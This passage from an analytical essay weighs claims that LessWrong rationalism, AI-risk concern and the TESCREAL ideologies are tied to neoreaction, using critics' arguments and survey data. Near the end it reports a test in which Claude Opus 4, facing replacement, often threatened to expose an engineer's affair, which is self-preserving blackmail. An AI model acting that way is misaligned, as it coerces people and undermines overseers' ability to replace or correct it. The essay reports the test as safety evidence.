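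The paper's practical conclusion does not depend on the history. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols" instead of AGI. Engineers can test a translation program because they know what it is supposed to do, but they cannot draw up a complete set of tests for a machine meant to do everything.

#### Replies to the label

Brennan grants that the label explains something. Yudkowsky thinks AI research should stop because nobody knows how to build a general AI that would not wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be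 more obvious to a medieval peasant than their disagreements.

Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats these shared premises as a single creed. An effective altruist may worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has joked that he is apparently great friends with cosmists although he has never met one. The critics have a partial answer in Globaia's guide, which states that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to the ideologies. This qualification makes the critics' claim easier to defend, but much less informative about any particular person who worries about AI.

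Torres also asks what a belief in utopia might permit. If the future could contain trillions of happy people, they write, "what exactly is off the table for protecting and preserving this end?" Some longtermist philosophers have argued that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh the certain deaths of many living people. Brennan replies that moral philosophy is full of repugnant thought experiments, and that these philosophers usually treat this result as a paradox to solve. People who work on AI risk also tend to expect advanced AI well before 2100, so their case does not depend on a one-in-a-billion chance. If AI might kill everyone within 30 years, it deserves attention for the sake of people already alive.

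That answers the charge that concern about AI requires indifference to the present. It is a weaker answer to Torres's worry about fanaticism, because Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on philosophical conclusions and that the danger comes from this. Brennan also says almost nothing about eugenics, the main subject of the First Monday paper.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticized the label from the left in their 2023 essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which supports both transhumanist technologies and egalitarian politics. He and Sennesh share some of the critics' objections to these philosophies and to Silicon Valley's elites. But they argue that each philosophy has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore, and that the acronym makes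 incompatible views look like the program of a cabal.

"Conspiracy theory" is too strong. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom each fit several of the seven labels, but people with similar interests can know one another without a secret plan. The point about progressive wings is better, since a tradition with socialist members cannot be reactionary simply because of its ancestry. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the genealogical method to the critics and traces their language about millenarianism to theological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. As an attack on Gebru and Torres, it has the same weakness as their argument, because the origin of the critics' language does not make them wrong.

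The label is still in use. Hughes and Sennesh argued against it again in November 2025 on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*, where they also discussed what a left-wing futurism might look like. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, online by July 2026, uses the seven ideologies to explain to general readers why companies are building AGI. Gebru and Torres have also applied the term to Donald Trump's second presidency because of his work with Elon Musk, which brings their critique closer to Haider's subject. In 2026 the philosopher Seth Lazar called the concept "highly polemical" and said it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which does not address Lazar's second point.

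### Three different arguments

Readers often group these critics together, but they make different claims.

| | Haider | Sandifer | Gebru and Torres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link claimed | Anissimov's career, and a likeness between the basilisk and hyperstition | Shared acquaintances, blogs and funding | Descent from eugenics |
| Harm feared | Biased machines and concentrated ownership | The alt-right and climate catastrophe | Discriminatory systems and unaccountable power |
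| View of AI risk | Less urgent than who owns existing machines | Yudkowsky is a crank on the subject | Developers should not build AGI |

Haider is closest to Gebru and Torres on the harm AI companies do to people now, and all three cite discrimination by existing systems. They disagree about the source of that harm. Haider blames capitalism and would presumably expect a company without transhumanists to behave much the same way. Sandifer is less interested in AI. She asks what the left should do if catastrophe is already certain, and the Goodreads reviewer identifies that catastrophe as climate change.

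Sandifer's dismissal of AI risk rests on Yudkowsky's standing. She wrote in 2016 that he had "literally no significant accomplishments" in artificial intelligence and that a charity evaluator had judged donations to his institute likely to harm its own cause. His reputation has since changed, and *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile New Statesman article by Gareth Watkins (2025), calls him one of the key figures behind the AI industry's ideas. Neither reputation is evidence about whether an advanced AI would escape human control.

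Gebru and Torres are much closer to Yudkowsky on policy than their account of his ideology suggests. He wants an indefinite pause in AI research, and Torres supports a moratorium that might be permanent. Torres nonetheless criticizes Yudkowsky for proposing a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that kept developing AI, even at the risk of nuclear war. Brennan responds that any moratorium would need some threat of force, and that Torres has not explained how their moratorium would work without one.

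## The rationalists' reply and the evidence

### Did neoreaction come out of LessWrong?

Haider relied on Breitbart's claim that neoreactionaries "appeared quite by accident, growing from debates on LessWrong.com". In the Breitbart writers' explanation, LessWrong told its members to think like machines and to stop caring about their social standing or other people's feelings, and people trained this way naturally turned against liberal pieties.

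LessWrong users argued about the passage after Trump's 2016 victory. One called it historically inaccurate but accepted that the forum and Yarvin's blog shared more readers than chance would produce. This user thought Yudkowsky and Yarvin both attract a certain type of contrarian nerd. Another suspected that the story suited everyone who repeated it, since a fringe movement welcomes any appearance of support and its opponents like to have a single enemy. Somebody urged the first user to publish a correction because future historians of the alt-right would read Breitbart, but the user was too busy.

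The dates support the first user. According to RationalWiki's entry *Neoreactionary movement*, Yarvin began as a commenter on a right-wing blog called 2Blowhards, and his manifesto first appeared there as a guest post in April 2007, 22 months before LessWrong opened. Overcoming Bias, the blog LessWrong split off from, is a more plausible influence, because it began in November 2006 and Yarvin commented there extensively. But its writers would have had only five months to turn him against democracy, and neither Haider nor Sandifer points to a post that did so.

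Most of Yarvin's followers, though, arrived later, when LessWrong was busy. One LessWrong user who admired neoreaction described it as a piece of the "rationalist diaspora", people who had left because the forum was a bad place to say anything politically incorrect. LessWrong discouraged political argument under the slogan "politics is the mind-killer". Another user noticed that neoreactionaries wrote in LessWrong's jargon. These are two people's impressions, but they fit Anissimov's career, and they support a narrower claim than Breitbart's. LessWrong seems to have given some recruits and a way of writing to a movement that already had its doctrine.

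Yudkowsky publicly rejected neoreaction in April 2016. In his review of Sandifer's book that September, Adam Riggio wrote that Yudkowsky had many reactionary fans even though he found their racist politics disgusting. Yudkowsky's hostility is good evidence of his own views, but little evidence of what some of his readers took from the forum.

### How many rationalists are neoreactionaries?

The usual reply cites a 2016 survey in which 28 of 3,060 respondents, or 0.92%, called themselves neoreactionary. The count is right, but the percentage is probably too low. The 28 appear in part four of the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016), in a table of charitable donations by political label whose rows add up to only 1,515 people. If the table covers everyone who chose a label, neoreactionaries were 1.8% of them. Most of the remaining respondents had quit before the political questions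 or skipped them. Part one of the analysis graphs how respondents dropped off as the survey went on.

Doubling the figure still leaves a very small group. The same table lists 245 left-libertarians, 237 social democrats and 217 progressives. There were slightly fewer neoreactionaries than futarchists (31), who want prediction markets to choose government policy, and about twice as many neoreactionaries as communists (13).

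Later LessWrong surveys were much smaller, with 186 respondents in 2022, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. They offered "reactionary" as a label, which old-fashioned monarchists could also choose.

| Survey | Label | People who chose it | Share of those choosing a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Neoreactionary | 28 | 1.8% |
| 2022 | Reactionary | 3 | 1.8% |
| 2023 | Reactionary | 6 | 1.2% |
| 2024 | Reactionary | 3 | 1.2% |

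In 2023, 32% of those who chose a political label were liberals, 25% libertarians and 22% social democrats. Libertarians had been the largest group in the *2022 Survey Results*, at 34%. LessWrong's *Surveys* index page lists another census that opened in December 2025, but no results from it.

The wording of the question matters a good deal with numbers this small. Scott Alexander's blog surveys once offered the option "neoreactionary, such as Singapore". He suspected that people who just liked Singapore were choosing it, so for the 2022 survey he changed the example to the writings of Curtis Yarvin. The number of neoreactionaries fell by more than half. *ACX Survey Results 2022* reports 7,341 respondents, so the drop is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. It suggests that some earlier counts were too high.

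Other features of the surveys could make the counts too low. On the 2024 form, respondents chose the label they identified with most, so a libertarian who also admired Yarvin would count only as a libertarian. Respondents were volunteers, and anyone who had left LessWrong to discuss neoreaction elsewhere was less likely to see the survey.

#### Membership and influence

The critics ask both how many LessWrong readers are neoreactionaries and how many neoreactionaries read LessWrong. Even a perfect count of the readers would answer only the first question. A LessWrong user explained the difference with invented numbers. In the example, a society has 10 neoreactionaries and 10,000 liberals, and 5 of the neoreactionaries and 500 of the liberals read LessWrong. Neoreactionaries are then about 1% of the readers, so a survey finds almost none. But half of the movement reads LessWrong, and its members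 could reasonably think of the forum as one of theirs.

In his Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Alexander describes neoreaction as "a few hundred very online people" playing at monarchy. If the movement had 300 members, the 28 people in the 2016 survey would be about 9% of it. This is a rough calculation, since Alexander was not offering a census and some of the 28 may have meant little by the label. Still, when rationalists stress how small the movement was, they make its overlap with their own community look larger.

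Neoreactionaries themselves encouraged the association. LessWrong users found their forum on a neoreactionary blog's map of neoreactionary websites. RationalWiki reproduces a map from April 2013 and doubts that more than half the people on it would have thought they belonged there.

Anissimov is the best example of what a survey misses, because it would count him as one response among thousands even though he had been the media director of the leading AI-risk organization. He named his neoreactionary blog More Right, which makes sense only to people who know LessWrong. In a 2019 article in Third Text, Ana Teixeira Pinto presented More Right and Roko's basilisk as products of a new kind of fascist ideology.

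Anissimov's case is evidence that a person could go from AI risk to neoreaction and keep using the community's vocabulary. It is much weaker evidence that neoreaction shaped thinking about AI risk. To show that, a critic would need to find neoreactionary ideas in MIRI's research or policy advice. Haider identifies none, and Anissimov's job at MIRI was publicity.

A few vocal people can also give outsiders the wrong idea of a community. Alexander had the impression that commenters on his posts about crime wanted ever tougher punishments. But in the *ACX Survey Results 2025*, based on 5,975 responses, he reports that 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. Only 7.4% had a favorable view of Trump, up from 4.3% the year before. A journalist who read the comments would have formed a different picture, but newcomers read the comments too and may be influenced by them.

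People with different political labels can also share opinions that the labels don't reveal. In the 2016 survey, 74% had a positive or mostly positive view of other parents genetically modifying their children for improvement. Gebru and Torres would consider that more significant than the number of neoreactionaries. It shows unusual comfort with enhancement, but the survey gave a lower risk of schizophrenia as one example of improvement, and approving of parents' choices is very different from supporting Land's idea of a genetic elite.

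### Did debate weaken neoreaction or spread it?

Rationalists disagreed about whether to argue with neoreactionaries at all. One LessWrong user argued that the forum could refuse to discuss creationism because people had refuted it thoroughly elsewhere, but that neoreaction was new, and if it was bad, somebody had to show why. The user also expected outsiders to confuse rationalists with neoreactionaries whatever LessWrong did, and preferred that they know the forum as a place where people criticized neoreactionary ideas.

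Critics reply that giving neoreaction a polite hearing helps the movement, as Armistead's phrase "incubation centre" implies. The obvious example is Alexander, who wrote a sympathetic summary of the movement's ideas before publishing his rebuttal, the "Anti-Reactionary FAQ", in 2013. A reader could have found the summary and missed the rebuttal.

Ten years later, Alexander "tentatively" concluded that the rebuttal had not been worth it. The movement's supporters decided that he must like them because he engaged with them at all, and they commented on his blog for years. He thus partly concedes the critics' point, since his long attack on neoreaction brought neoreactionaries to a popular rationalist blog. But he does not report that anyone joined the movement because of him.

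His account of why people joined neoreaction gives some support to the case for open discussion. He thinks the movement had a few interesting ideas and many terrible ones, and that it won over some decent people because they had never met the interesting ideas anywhere else and assumed they had to accept the rest as well. One of the interesting ideas was that American governments used to build housing and infrastructure faster and more cheaply. Neoreactionaries concluded that the past was better in general and that authoritarian rule was the remedy. Campaigners for new housing have since shown that they can win within a democracy.

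Alexander makes a similar argument about Yarvin's plan to divide the world into small territories, each with its own dictator. The dictators would have to govern well to keep residents, but Yarvin never explained what would happen if they were evil. Charter cities, in which a country lets a company develop a small area under its own rules, keep the competition while the national government remains responsible for human rights. Both examples suggest that an opponent can do more by offering a better version of an attractive idea than by refusing to discuss it.

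But Alexander attributes almost none of the movement's decline to debate. Neoreactionaries wanted competent elites to rule ordinary people, and in 2016 American conservatives chose a populist who attacked elites. The alt-right then attracted the young people who wanted an edgier conservatism. Later, Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine and Xi Jinping's handling of China's economy weakened the idea that dictators are more competent, which had been more plausible around 2013. Alexander admits that this last judgment covers only a few years and could reverse. If he is right about the causes, his 30,000 words did little to stop neoreaction, and probably little to spread it.

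He also calls the movement "stillborn" and says it "went nowhere". In *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries*, Yuk Hui (2025) concludes nearly the opposite. Hui remembers neoreaction in 2017 as largely underground, popular on message boards and among small groups of Land's readers. He argues that the 2024 election "officially recognized" it and brought it into the White House through JD Vance, who has ties to Yarvin and Thiel. By February 2025, in his view, Yarvin was almost a household name, and Land's "Dark Enlightenment" was finding young readers in China.

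Later events have undermined Alexander's claim that neoreaction "went nowhere". Hui's phrase "officially recognized" is also too strong, since Americans voted for Trump and Vance and not for Yarvin's program. The two writers disagree partly because they define neoreaction differently. Alexander means a self-described movement that wanted openly elitist rule, and he noticed that Yarvin had apparently stopped using its name. Yarvin now praises democracy as a way for the people to install a powerful leader who will control the oligarchs. That version was much easier to promote to Trump's supporters, so the original movement's failure may have contributed to the success Hui describes.

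Hui attributes neoreaction's rise to the contradictions of globalization, which first extended American power and then took jobs from American workers and created rivals abroad. His explanation does not depend on LessWrong, since a dispute among bloggers in 2013 would have made little difference to those contradictions.

### Does origin bear on whether AI risk is real?

Even if the critics were right about all of this history, and LessWrong had produced neoreaction, it would not follow that advanced AI is safe. Whether Yudkowsky is right depends on how AI systems behave and what engineers can do about it, not on the politics of the first people to worry.

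The origins of a belief can still affect how much trust it deserves. If people came to fear AI because of science fiction, or because the fear made programmers feel important, their conviction would be poor evidence of danger, and a reader who had relied on their authority would have less reason to worry. But that would not be a reason to think the fear is mistaken, and the reader would still have to examine the arguments and the machines. Most genealogical arguments about AI risk omit this step.

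The critics' best answer is that origins shape which harms get attention. A community of well-paid programmers may notice a threat to the whole species sooner than a biased algorithm that affects other people. This claim is about priorities, so it can be true even if AI risk is real.

The 2016 survey offers some evidence on both sides. The organizers asked people to pick their two biggest worries if machines ended nearly all employment. The most common, with 1,066 votes, was that the rich would take all the resources, a worry in line with Haider's own views. The worry that machines would no longer need people and would kill them or leave them to starve received 416 votes. Respondents also reported giving about $484,000 in the previous year to the Against Malaria Foundation, more than they gave to MIRI ($142,000) and other existential-risk charities ($169,000) combined. Many of these people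 evidently cared about poverty and inequality as well as AI.

However, the organizers named 14 charities or kinds of charity, including one for "bug rights" as a joke, and none dealt with discrimination or surveillance by existing AI systems. Respondents could mention a group working on these problems only under "other". Few such groups existed in 2016, so this is modest evidence, but Gebru and Torres would predict this kind of omission.

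Evidence about AI systems themselves has improved since Haider wrote his essay. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on abilities and risks, for its model Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic said it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had more options, it preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

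The company and the engineer were fictional, so the model harmed nobody, and the setup was contrived. The test still shows a capable system choosing a harmful act that its makers did not want, which is the basic worry about AI risk. A reader can accept that result without knowing anything about LessWrong. Haider's question about who builds the machines is also relevant here, because the company that made the model also ran the test.

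Recent politics fits badly with the idea that concern about AI risk belongs to neoreaction. If it did, one might expect the Trump administration to share the concern, since it has neoreactionary connections. Trump's vice president is Hui's main evidence of neoreaction's success. But Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. Trump is not a neoreactionary, so his opinion is weak evidence about the movement's ideas.

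Alexander's history of those ideas is more direct evidence. He writes that Land's view of AI survives in effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose supporters want technology to advance faster. He says they dropped Land's racial theories and avoid talking about his enthusiasm for robots killing all humans. On this account, neoreaction's clearest descendants in the AI debate are people who want to speed AI up. Judging ideas strictly by their origins would then discredit the case for building AI quickly, but that argument would be just as poor as the same argument against concern about AI risk.
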